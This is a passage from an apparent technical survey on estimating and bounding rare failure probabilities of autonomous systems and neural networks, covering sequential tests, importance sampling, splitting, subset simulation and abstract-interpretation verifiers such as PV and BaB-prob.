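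Unlike repeated confidence intervals, this test accounts for the user checking the results after every run. Younes and colleagues note that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average when the true probability is at either end of the region. The test still needs many runs when failures are rare. With a limit of one in a million and a region from 0.5 to 1.5 in a million, even a system that never fails needs 4.6 million runs to be approved.

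### Simulation compared with numerical solution

In 2004, Younes and colleagues compared the two approaches by using PRISM's numerical solver and Wald's test on continuous-time models. The models included a pair of queues, a server that visits several stations in turn, and a cluster of workstations that can break down. They checked properties such as "the network becomes full within T time units with probability below 0.5". Each program could use 700 megabytes of memory on a 500-megahertz computer.

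The numerical solver had to store three numbers for every state, which limited it to 31 million states in theory and about 27 million in practice. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of states. Simulation never ran out of memory, and the charts for the server model extend to 10¹⁴ states. For the queues, simulation time grew only with the square root of the number of states, because larger queues made each run longer but did not require more runs. For the cluster, about 400 runs were enough at every time limit, because the true probability was far from the threshold of 0.1.

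Numerical solution had an advantage when the time limit was long, because the solver could stop once it detected that the probabilities had settled, while each simulated run of the queues had to continue to the end. Extra accuracy added almost nothing to the solver's running time but could add a lot to the simulation's. In the extended study of 2006, Younes and colleagues found that reducing both error rates of the test from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ roughly doubled the simulation time, but making the indifference region a hundred times narrower multiplied the simulation time by a hundred. For a server with ten stations, simulation took as long as the numerical solver once the region extended only 0.00007 to each side of the probability threshold.

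They concluded that simulation is worth trying first while engineers are still designing a system, and that numerical methods are better when the result must be very accurate. The experiments favoured simulation because every property had a time limit, which gave every run a natural end, and because the probability limits in the main comparison were 0.5 and 0.1, far above the rates that matter for rare failures.

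They also combined the two methods for a robot that must reach its goal in time while keeping at least a 50% chance of contacting its base. The numerical solver computed the chance of contact from every state, and simulation tested whether the robot would arrive. On large models, this was faster than numerical solution alone.

Later comparisons covered more tools. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the field's first tool competition, held in 2019 with nine tools and 100 benchmark problems. Budde and colleagues write that simulation can easily beat exhaustive methods in such competitions when the rules allow statistical answers.

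### Properties without a time limit

The question of whether the robot ever crashes has no time limit, but each run still ends because the robot eventually reaches the goal or crashes. A language model's answer also ends, at the latest when it reaches its maximum length. In other systems, a run may continue forever, so the simulator needs a rule for when to cut it off.

A run that has moved back and forth between two states for a long time may be trapped there, in which case it will never fail. Or one of the states may have an unlikely exit that leads to a failure, and the run will eventually take it. In an example from *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015), such an exit would change the probability in question from 0.5 to 1, however small the chance of taking it in any one step.

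Simulation alone can't show whether a run that keeps moving between two states can ever leave them, but it can bound the chance of a missed exit if the user knows the smallest transition probability in the model. If that probability is 0.01 and the run has taken 500 transitions from each state without leaving the pair, the chance that it would have missed an existing exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The simulator can then end the run. Earlier methods calculated a sufficient run length in advance, and that length grows exponentially with the number of states.

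The number of visits needed depends on that smallest probability. If it is 10⁻⁸, the simulator has to visit each state about 460 million times for 99% confidence. It also has to store which states it has visited, so it loses part of its memory advantage.

### Models with open choices

A simulator can only run an MDP if something picks the actions. When a neural policy picks them, the result is an induced Markov chain and all the guarantees above apply. But a user may want the highest failure probability that any policy could cause. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that many statistical tools implicitly pick actions uniformly at random, so they estimate the failure probability under random choices instead of the highest one.

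Their own method, lightweight strategy sampling, tries out many policies without storing any of them. Each policy is a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with several actions, the simulator feeds this number and a description of the state into a hash function, which turns them into a scrambled but repeatable number that determines the action. A policy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, and a different policy number gives an unrelated set of choices.

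Sampling works on very large models. On a treasure-hunting problem with 126 million states, the exhaustive tool had not finished after an hour, while sampling took between 3 and 12 seconds. The quality of the results varied widely. In another version of that problem, with 26 million states, the trade-offs found by sampling fell short of the best possible ones by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1 at their worst point. In a problem about carrying breakable bottles, the factor was between 44 and 117.

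The guarantee is also one-sided, because strategy sampling can show that an environment is dangerous but not that it is safe under every policy. If one of the sampled policies fails with a probability of at least 0.2, the maximum failure probability over all policies is at least 0.2. The tool has to use a stricter confidence level for each policy, because among thousands of 95% intervals many will be wrong. But a worse policy may exist that the tool never sampled. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) notes that the method comes close to the optimum only if good policies are common. If the worst outcome requires one particular choice out of two in each of 30 states, only one policy in a billion produces it, and a sample of 10,000 policies has about a one in 100,000 chance of including that policy.

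An upper limit requires learning the model itself. The tool simulates each action many times and computes an interval for each of its transition probabilities. From the resulting interval MDP, a numerical solver can bound the maximum failure probability from both sides. If the bounds are too far apart, the tool collects more data and tries again. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods of this kind reused the full error allowance in every round, which invalidated their proofs. By using confidence sequences, their tool kept the guarantee and needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the one earlier method they considered sound. But it has to store the transitions it learns, so state-space explosion becomes a problem again.

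## How can simulation reach failures too rare to observe?

Plain simulation finds failures only by chance, so rarer failures take more runs. Estimating the robot's crash probability to within 10% took about 346,000 runs. If one aircraft encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulation so that failures become common, then corrects for the change. Splitting keeps the original probabilities but starts new runs from the points where earlier runs came closest to failing.

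### Importance sampling

Let P(ω) be the probability of a run ω in the original model and Q(ω) its probability in the changed model. F(ω) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The simulator draws runs from the changed model and gives each one the weight

w(ω) = P(ω) / Q(ω)

The estimate of the failure probability p is the average of w(ω) · F(ω) over all runs. A failure that the change has made ten times as likely counts for a tenth. The expected value of the estimate is

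Σ Q(ω) · [P(ω) / Q(ω)] · F(ω) = Σ P(ω) · F(ω) = p

where the sums go over all runs. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. The proof requires full coverage: every failing run that is possible in the original model must also be possible in the changed one.

For the robot, suppose we raise the probability of a crash near the hazard from 0.01 to 0.5. About one run in 19 now crashes. A crash on the first visit to the hazard has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because all the other probabilities on the path are unchanged and cancel out. Each earlier visit that the robot survived multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In the changed model, a run crashes on its k-th visit with probability 0.05ᵏ, so the expected value of the estimate is

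0.05 · 0.02 + 0.05² · 0.02 · 1.98 + … = 0.001 / (1 − 0.099) = 1/901

which is the correct crash probability. The variance of a single run's result falls from about 0.00111 to 0.0000236, or 47-fold, so about 7,400 runs achieve the precision that took 346,000 before.

The saving is much larger for the safer robot, which crashes from "near hazard" with probability 10⁻⁸. Plain simulation needed 346 billion runs, but if we raise that crash probability to 0.5 as well, 7,400 runs are again enough.

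With an ideal change, every run would fail and have the same weight. For the original robot, this change would always send it from "clear" to the hazard and make it crash there with probability 0.901. Every run would have weight 1/901, so a single run would give the exact answer. But calculating the ideal change requires the crash probability from every state, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

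Practical methods approximate the ideal change to the sampling distribution. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of runs, shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to failing, and repeats. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the change depend on the system's current state, as the ideal change does for the robot. On four systems that make a sequence of decisions, their estimates were more accurate than those from plain simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

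### Missing a route to failure

Suppose the safer robot can crash in a second way. At each step in "clear", a shelf falls on it with probability 10⁻⁹, which doubles its overall crash probability to 2.2 · 10⁻⁹. An analyst who doesn't know about the shelf raises only the crash probability near the hazard and simulates 7,400 runs. The shelf almost certainly doesn't fall in any of them, so the analyst gets an estimate of about 1.1 · 10⁻⁹, half the true value, with a calculated error of only 10%.

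The estimate is still unbiased, because the shelf can fall in the changed model too. It falls in about one repetition in 130,000, and that crash has a weight of about 1, which makes the estimate about 60,000 times too high. On average, these rare overestimates balance the underestimates. If the changed model had left out the shelf, the estimate would be too low on average, and no number of runs would correct the error.

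Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that an estimate can miss some failures and still appear accurate, even in a very simple problem. In their example, a number drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 counts as a failure if it is very high or very low, but the analyst samples only around the high failures. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate is very likely to be close to the probability of the high failures alone, with a small apparent error, even if the low failures are more likely.

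They found the same pattern in an experiment with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. It performed well with two bell curves, but an analyst has to know or guess that two are needed. Splitting also gave estimates that were 30–40% too low on this problem.

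Their remedy is to use a first batch of runs to learn a region that contains every failure, and then estimate the probability of that region. This estimate is an upper limit on the failure probability, up to sampling error. The learned region is only certain to contain every failure if making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This assumption may be reasonable for the braking of the car in front, but a neural network's errors need not follow it.

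### Splitting

Splitting works best when a system approaches failure gradually. Suppose a robot drives beside a ledge. At each step it slips 1 cm towards the ledge with probability 1/11 or steers 1 cm back with probability 10/11. A run starts 1 cm off course and ends when the robot is back on course (0 cm) or falls off the ledge (7 cm). The exact probability of falling is 9/(10⁷ − 1), or about 9 · 10⁻⁷. Plain simulation would need about 427 million runs to estimate it to within 10%.

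To reach 7 cm, the robot must first reach 2 cm, then 3 cm and so on. The probability of falling is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(reach 2) · P(reach 3 | reached 2) · … · P(reach 7 | reached 6)

The first factor is 0.091, the second is 0.099, and the other four are almost exactly 0.1, so none of the six steps is rare. The simulator starts 21,000 runs at 1 cm, of which about 1,900 reach 2 cm. It then starts 21,000 new runs at 2 cm, counts how many reach 3 cm, and continues in the same way. Finally, it multiplies the six fractions to get the estimate.

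Because the six stages are independent, their squared relative errors add, giving a total of about 55/N for N runs per stage. With N = 21,000, the estimate is within 10% at 95% confidence. This takes 126,000 runs in total, about 3,400 times fewer than plain simulation needs. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of the number of stages. A probability of 10⁻¹², split into twelve factors of 0.1, would take about 500,000 runs instead of 384 trillion.

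In this example, every run that reaches 2 cm is in the same state. A real robot would arrive at different speeds and angles, so the simulator has to save the complete state of each successful run and start the next stage from these states. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) distinguishes this scheme, called fixed effort, from RESTART, which splits a run whenever it reaches a new level and merges the copies when they fall back.

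The user also needs an importance function, a score that ranks states by how likely they are to lead to failure. For the ledge, this is the distance from the course. The score is harder to choose when failure depends on timing, for example when a system fails only if a repair takes longer than its backup battery lasts. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that earlier methods of deriving the score automatically were ineffective for such failures, and includes the timers in the score.

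The levels should be close enough together that a good share of runs reaches the next one, because otherwise each stage becomes a rare-event problem itself. Levels that are too close together waste computation on unnecessary stages. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses levels set in advance. Adaptive splitting chooses them during the simulation, for example by setting each level at the score that the best 10% of runs have reached.

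### Subset simulation

An image classifier makes its decision in one step, so there is no half-finished run to continue. Subset simulation, a close relative of splitting, makes small random changes to the input instead. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, who apply it to prompts, describe the standard procedure. With 1,000 samples per level, it works as follows:

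1. Draw 1,000 inputs from their distribution and score each by how close the network's output is to a failure.
2. Set the first level at the score that the best 100 inputs reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Use the 100 survivors as starting points for 1,000 new inputs, by making a series of small random changes to them. Reject any change that takes an input below the level. Accept a change to a less likely input only some of the time, so that the new inputs follow the original distribution restricted to scores above the level.
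4. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are failures.

Each completed level contributes a factor of 0.1. If 230 of the 1,000 inputs fail after four levels, the estimate is 0.1⁴ · 0.23 = 2.3 · 10⁻⁵.

The error is harder to calculate than the estimate because the inputs are not independent. New inputs copied from the same survivor start out identical. Until the random changes move them apart, the 1,000 inputs contain little more information than the 100 survivors, and a formula that treats them as 1,000 independent trials gives an interval that is too narrow. In ordinary splitting, runs that continue from the same saved state share a history and cause the same problem. One solution is to repeat the entire procedure many times and measure how much the estimates vary, but this can't reveal a failure region that every repetition misses.

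### Neural networks and driving systems

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) were early to apply splitting to neural networks, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They used adaptive splitting with random changes to the input, as in subset simulation, and tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties the network should satisfy, 172 could be violated and 328 could not.

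Splitting found violations of 172 of the 500 properties. Plain sampling, with 10 billion inputs per property, missed the violations of 8 of those 172. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per property, and plain sampling took about 3 minutes. For the more common violations, where plain sampling was reliable, the two methods' estimates agreed closely.

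Webb and colleagues kept the best 10% of 10,000 inputs at each level and made 1,000 random changes to each new input, so every level after the first took about 10 million evaluations of the network. Keeping a larger share biased the estimates, especially with fewer random changes. They also estimated how often small disturbances changed the output of an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

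Adaptive splitting would run forever if no violation existed, so Webb and colleagues stop when the estimated probability of a violation falls below a chosen minimum and report 0. Finding a violation proves that the network can fail, but a result of 0 is only statistical evidence that it can't.

More recent results show that accuracy depends heavily on the score and the levels. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested standard subset simulation on a classifier of handwritten digits. It estimated an average error probability of 0.0096, but the true value was about 0.0040. They then replaced the hand-written score with one based on a second network, trained to separate failures from normal inputs. This reduced the average error of the estimates by a factor of 400 to 500. The failures were common enough for plain sampling to provide the true values, so the test doesn't establish the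 same accuracy for much rarer failures.

For driving systems, finding failures can be much easier than estimating their probability. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where a car cuts in ahead of it. They added random errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. In 2,000 plain runs, the truck never crashed.

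They then trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose the errors, and 94.6% of its 300 test runs ended in a collision. However, nearly all of these collisions followed a similar pattern, and the errors that caused them were very unlikely. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous errors, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more likely. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine.

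Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions to recover their original probability. The 2,000 runs without a collision do put an upper limit of about 0.15% on the crash rate, at 95% confidence and under the assumed perception errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adds that an unbiased estimate of a real crash rate requires simulated traffic with the same driving behaviour and the same frequency of dangerous events as real traffic.

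### Which guarantees survive

Importance sampling is unbiased if it can sample every failure that is possible under the original distribution. Splitting is unbiased if the levels are fixed in advance and each stage starts from correctly saved states. Webb and colleagues note that when the levels are adaptive and the inputs are changed at random, the proof of unbiasedness assumes perfect sampling at every level, which real implementations only approximate.

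An unbiased estimate can still be too low almost every time, as the falling shelf showed, so a safety argument also needs a confidence interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't apply, because the results are no longer a simple count of independent failures. The usual intervals for these methods rely on the central limit theorem, so their stated confidence is guaranteed only as the number of runs approaches infinity.

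A guarantee for a finite number of runs is possible if no failure can have more than a known weight W. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z is the estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and N is the number of runs. Drawing a share α of the samples from a distribution that favours failures, and the rest from the original distribution, limits each weight to at most 1/(1 − α).

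This guarantee can require many runs when failures are rare. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 17/N, so showing that p is below one in a million takes more than 17 million runs. Plain simulation needs only 3 million runs if none of them fails. A distribution that makes some inputs more likely must make others less likely, and if failures could be anywhere, the analyst still has to check those others.

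Knowledge of the system can remove this obstacle. The original robot can crash only near the hazard. If we raise the probability of drifting there from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability of crashing once there to 0.5, no crash can have a weight above 0.004. With 10,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the overall crash probability is then typically about 0.00116, compared with 0.00182 from plain simulation with 11 crashes in 10,000 runs.

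Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and an allowed one-in-a-million chance that the bound was wrong, their upper limit on the failure probability was 0.0138. Plain simulation gave a limit of 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137. The gain was small, partly because these failures were not very rare and the sampling distribution meant to produce more of them missed some.

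Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for subset simulation that holds even if the user stops early. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This gives a lower limit on the failure probability, but a safety argument needs an upper limit.

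## How does abstract interpretation bound the probability of a bad output?

Abstract interpretation can put an upper limit on the failure probability with no sampling error. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the technique in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Given a set of inputs, it computes a set that is certain to contain every output those inputs can produce. A neural network is a program built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so the technique works for networks too.

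The simplest case is a network that runs once on a random input, as an image classifier does. (Policies that act over many steps are harder, because the analyser's overestimates build up from one step to the next.) Take a tiny network with one input x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. Suppose the output is unsafe when y exceeds 0.4. This happens when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true probability of an unsafe output is 0.2. Nobody can work out this probability by hand for a network with thousands of neurons.

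### Passing a set of inputs through a layer

Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. In the example, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. The value of 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) is also between 0 and 1. The difference y is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This is correct but much wider than the true range, 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second.

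Zonotopes keep track of some of these connections. A zonotope describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of noise terms, which range from −1 to 1 and which different neurons can share. Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes in AI², their 2018 analyser for neural networks. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, so 2x − 1 = ε. Adding neurons and multiplying them by weights causes no loss of precision. ReLU does, because ε could be positive or negative. The analyser encloses ReLU(ε) in a band, 0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η, where η is a new noise term. Then

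y = (0.5 + 0.5ε) − (0.5ε + 0.25 + 0.25η) = 0.25 − 0.25η

The ε terms cancel, and y is between 0 and 0.5, which is the exact range. In larger networks, zonotopes also overestimate the range, because every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds another noise term.

Many recent verifiers use a related method called CROWN, which encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is at least 0 and at most x, so the output y is between 0 and x. It can exceed 0.4 only if x does, so the probability of an unsafe output is at most 0.6.

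### Splitting the input region

If the computed range contains both safe and unsafe outputs, the input region is undecided, and the verifier splits it into smaller pieces and analyses each one, a method called branch and bound. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe pieces, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided ones. The unresolved mass of a language model is accounted for in the same way.

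For the example, cutting the range of x into equal pieces gives these bounds:

| Pieces | Safe (intervals) | Unsafe (intervals) | Undecided (intervals) | Bounds with intervals | Bounds with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 to 0.3125 | 0.125 to 0.25 |

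With 16 pieces, one runs from x = 0.5 to x = 0.5625. The true outputs there are between 0.4375 and 0.5, all unsafe. Interval arithmetic computes a range of 0.375 to 0.5625, which includes some safe values, so the piece stays undecided. Zonotopes give the exact range, which proves the piece unsafe.

The first round already shows that the piece from 0 to 0.25 is safe, so a practical verifier would cut only the other pieces further.

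The analysis of the network does not depend on how likely each piece is, so if x followed a different distribution, the verifier would add up different probabilities for the same pieces. It can also work with a distribution that the user knows only roughly. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) attaches a range of probabilities, instead of a single number, to each interval of values. Suppose that each of the 16 pieces has a probability between 0.05 and 0.07. With interval arithmetic, one piece is unsafe and four are undecided, so the failure probability is between 0.05 and 5 × 0.07 = 0.35.

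### Two methods called probabilistic abstract interpretation

"Probabilistic abstract interpretation" refers to two different methods, only one of which gives bounds. David Monniaux developed that one around 2000, and Patrick Cousot and Michael Monerau generalised it in 2012. Their framework separates a program's random behaviour from the rest, so that an ordinary sound analysis can handle what happens after each random outcome. Branch and bound follows the same principle, since chance determines which piece the input falls in and the analyser covers everything that can happen within that piece.

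Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky proposed the other version, also in 2000. It looks for the closest approximation to a distribution instead of a set that is certain to contain it. Let A be a linear map that turns a detailed distribution into a coarse one, for example by adding up the probabilities in each category. The method uses the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of A, a linear map G for which A∘G and G∘A are both orthogonal projections. If A adds up the probabilities in each category, G spreads each total evenly over the category's members. The coarse version of a function f is then

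f# = A′ ∘ f ∘ G

This means spreading the probabilities evenly, applying f, and adding up the results by category again with A′, the corresponding map for the outputs.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2024) illustrates this with a layer that adds two inputs and applies ReLU. Each input is a whole number from −3 to 3, and all seven values are equally likely. The coarse description records only each input's sign, which is negative with probability 3/7, zero with probability 1/7 and positive with probability 3/7. The method gives a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, that the output is positive. This is exactly right because the inputs really are evenly spread.

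Suppose instead that every positive input is 3 and every negative input is −1, with the same probabilities for the signs. The coarse description has not changed, so the method still returns 0.43. But a positive and a negative input now always have a positive sum, so the true probability is 33/49, or about 0.67. A sound analysis would treat the sign of that sum as undecided and return bounds of 0.31 and 0.67, which are correct in both cases. Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledge that their framework addresses the average case, and they describe classical abstract interpretation as safe but sometimes imprecise.

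Their grid method divides the input space into cells, moves each cell's probability to its centre, and runs the network only on the centres. In one example, this reduces 490,000 points to 49. On the ReLU network above, it would give a failure probability of 0 with four cells and 0.25 with eight, while the true value is 0.2. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and a single result doesn't show which.

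The largest network they tried classifies handwritten digits and has 887,530 parameters. An image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so they divided it into 16 square patches and made each patch entirely dark or bright. This leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible images, few enough to run them all through the network. They found, for example, that the network tends to associate a bright top-left corner with the digit 3. The experiment gave some insight into the network but did not estimate a failure probability, and images made of 16 patches are a crude substitute for handwriting.

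In a second paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) replace the grid with other approximations. The distribution method fits a smooth curve to the input probabilities and transforms the curve at each layer. They demonstrate it by fitting three bell-shaped curves to 13 data points and passing the result through a one-neuron layer, f(x) = 2x + 1. The transformation formula uses the inverse of the layer's function, so it doesn't cover an ordinary ReLU layer. ReLU has no inverse because it turns every negative number into 0.

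The cluster method groups similar inputs and tracks only the centre of each group, or its centre and spread. Its example is a linear map with two inputs and two clusters. Zhang and Wiklicky leave real networks to future work for both methods. The bounding version is therefore the useful one for a safety argument, and it has had much more testing on trained networks.

### A branch-and-bound verifier

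Boetius and colleagues built a verifier called PV that starts with one box containing the whole input space. In each round, it picks the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling them would tighten the bounds most. It computes their output ranges with CROWN and adds the probability of each box it can settle to the safe or unsafe total. It splits each remaining box in two along one input, using a quick interval calculation to choose the split that would help most. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

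PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities, such as a fairness rule that a hiring network must accept disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones. PV bounds each probability separately, then uses interval arithmetic to bound their ratio.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, meaning that the true probability always lies within the bounds if the method for computing output ranges is correct. They also prove that, under two main conditions, PV is complete, meaning that it eventually settles every question. The quantity in question must not lie exactly on its limit, and the network's output must have zero probability of falling on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The completeness proof also requires a cutting rule that eventually cuts along every input. The rule used in the experiments does not guarantee this, but a variant that sometimes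 cuts the longest side does and is about as fast. Neither proof accounts for rounding errors.

A complete method can still take a long time to answer. The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and no efficient method is known for that. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular network is practical to verify.

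Boetius and colleagues ran their verifier, PV, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. On a set of fairness problems with two or three inputs, PV took a median of 4 seconds, while FairSquare, an earlier verifier, took 44. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes.

Other tests used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For 125 questions about how one of these networks reacts to small changes in its inputs, PV took 21 seconds on average. The reported average for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, was 33 minutes on a faster computer.

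### More inputs and larger networks

The number of inputs usually matters more than the number of neurons. Cutting each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a billion for nine. Branch and bound avoids most of them, because it only needs small boxes near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. But with d inputs, a boundary that runs across the whole space still passes through roughly 10^(d−1) of the 10^d boxes, so about a tenth of the probability remains undecided. Every further tenfold reduction in the undecided probability requires about 10^(d−1) times as many boxes, a factor of 1 for one input and 10,000 for five.

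To test the limits of PV, Boetius and colleagues used census data to train networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They increased the number of inputs from one to eight, which raised the number of different people the inputs could describe from only two to 2.4 billion. PV checked the fairness of networks with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but it could not finish within an hour for the network with eight.

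They also varied the size of the network while keeping four inputs. The time hardly changed, even with 10,000 neurons in a single layer. However, the larger networks were no better at the task, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated than those of the small ones. A large network that uses its extra capacity could be much harder to verify.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, reduce the number of boxes by choosing the cuts more carefully. They run the network on random sample inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs are near the safety limit, and fit a regression tree to them. A regression tree is a simple model that divides the input space into boxes, and its divisions tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The samples affect only where the cuts are made. CROWN then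 checks every box, so the final bounds are still certain.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the method took 47 to 386 seconds and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. A basic branch-and-bound method that always cuts the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of them. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, between 8% and 65% remained undecided, even though it has only a third as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network. The comparison is not quite fair, because Li and colleagues stopped cutting boxes at a probability of 10⁻³ for the rocket and 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu.

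Networks that process images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so splitting the input space along each one is impractical. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. It picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the negative and non-negative cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case.

For the small ReLU network, one such split gives the exact probability. If 2x − 1 is negative, y equals x, and the output is unsafe for x between 0.4 and 0.5. Otherwise, y equals 1 − x, and the output is unsafe for x between 0.5 and 0.6. Each interval has a probability of 0.1, so the total probability of an unsafe output is 0.2.

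Wang and Tsiotras compared this approach with PV on benchmarks from a 2025 competition for neural network verifiers. They added random noise to an input and asked whether the network would still give a correct result with a probability of at least 95%. The table shows how many problems each verifier settled within two minutes, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV (cuts inputs) | BaB-prob (splits on neurons) |
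|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 100% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on neurons works much better for networks with many inputs, but the number of cases can double with every split, so network size becomes the main obstacle. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the better version settled every problem for a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, but only 57% of them for one with ten layers of 1,024.

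Splitting on neurons also weakens the guarantee. Boetius and colleagues had pointed out that it produces irregularly shaped regions whose probability is slow to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and complete for ReLU networks if these probabilities are exact. In their experiments, they estimated the probabilities by random sampling, so the results hold with a stated confidence, above 99.99% for nearly all problems, rather than with certainty.

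### Rare failures

As with a partly explored model, the upper limit on the failure probability is always at least the undecided probability. To show that a failure is rare, the verifier has to reduce the undecided probability below the failure rate the user will accept.

The probability of a bad output is easy to bound when the network has only one input. Suppose the small ReLU network is unsafe only when y exceeds 0.5 − 5 · 10⁻¹⁰, which happens with probability 10⁻⁹. A verifier that uses zonotopes and repeatedly halves the undecided pieces of the input range has only two undecided pieces left after each round, one on each side of x = 0.5. After 31 rounds and 123 pieces in total, it has shown that the failure probability is between 0.93 · 10⁻⁹ and 1.86 · 10⁻⁹. Plain simulation would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁹.

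With five inputs, the probability of even a moderately rare failure is difficult to bound tightly. An earlier tool, which took more than 12 hours to calculate the exact rate, found that one of the ACAS Xu networks gives an unsafe output for 0.15% of inputs. PV's upper bound was 3.31% after ten seconds, 1.55% after a minute and 0.29% after an hour. Its lower bound was still 0 after a minute and reached 0.08% after an hour.

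Simulation can produce a similar interval much faster. About 15 of 10,000 random inputs would be unsafe, which would give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. A computer can run a network of this size 10,000 times in less than a second. Verification takes an hour, but it removes the 5% chance that the interval is wrong.

The difficulty also depends on where the failures are. If they all lie in one small region and the network is clearly safe everywhere else, the verifier can show that most of the space is safe using a few large boxes. If the network's output comes close to the safety limit in many places, the verifier has to divide all of those places into tiny boxes, even if none of them contains a failure.

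Practical shortcuts set a minimum for the undecided probability too. Li and colleagues stop working on a box once its probability falls below 10⁻⁵. Thousands of these boxes can remain, which is how 7.6% of the probability can stay undecided. Their inputs are also unbounded, so they analyse only a large box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. The probability outside it stays undecided however long the verifier runs. PV avoids this problem by cutting further out each time it splits an unbounded box.

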